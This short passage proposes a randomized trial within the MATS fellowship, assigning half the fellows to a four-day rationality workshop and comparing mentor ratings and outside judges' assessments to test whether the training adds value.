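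A fellowship would be a good place to test whether rationality training adds anything to mentorship. MATS could let mentors choose their fellows as usual, then randomly assign half of the fellows to a four-day workshop at the start and give the other half four more days of research. Nobody would lose a place, and the trial could use the ratings mentors already give every fellow. With 120 fellows, it could reliably detect an effect as small as about 0.5 standard deviations. MATS now plans three programmes a year, so combining two years of programmes of that size would lower this threshold to about 0.2. Mentors would probably find out who had attended the workshop, so outside judges should assess the final papers too.
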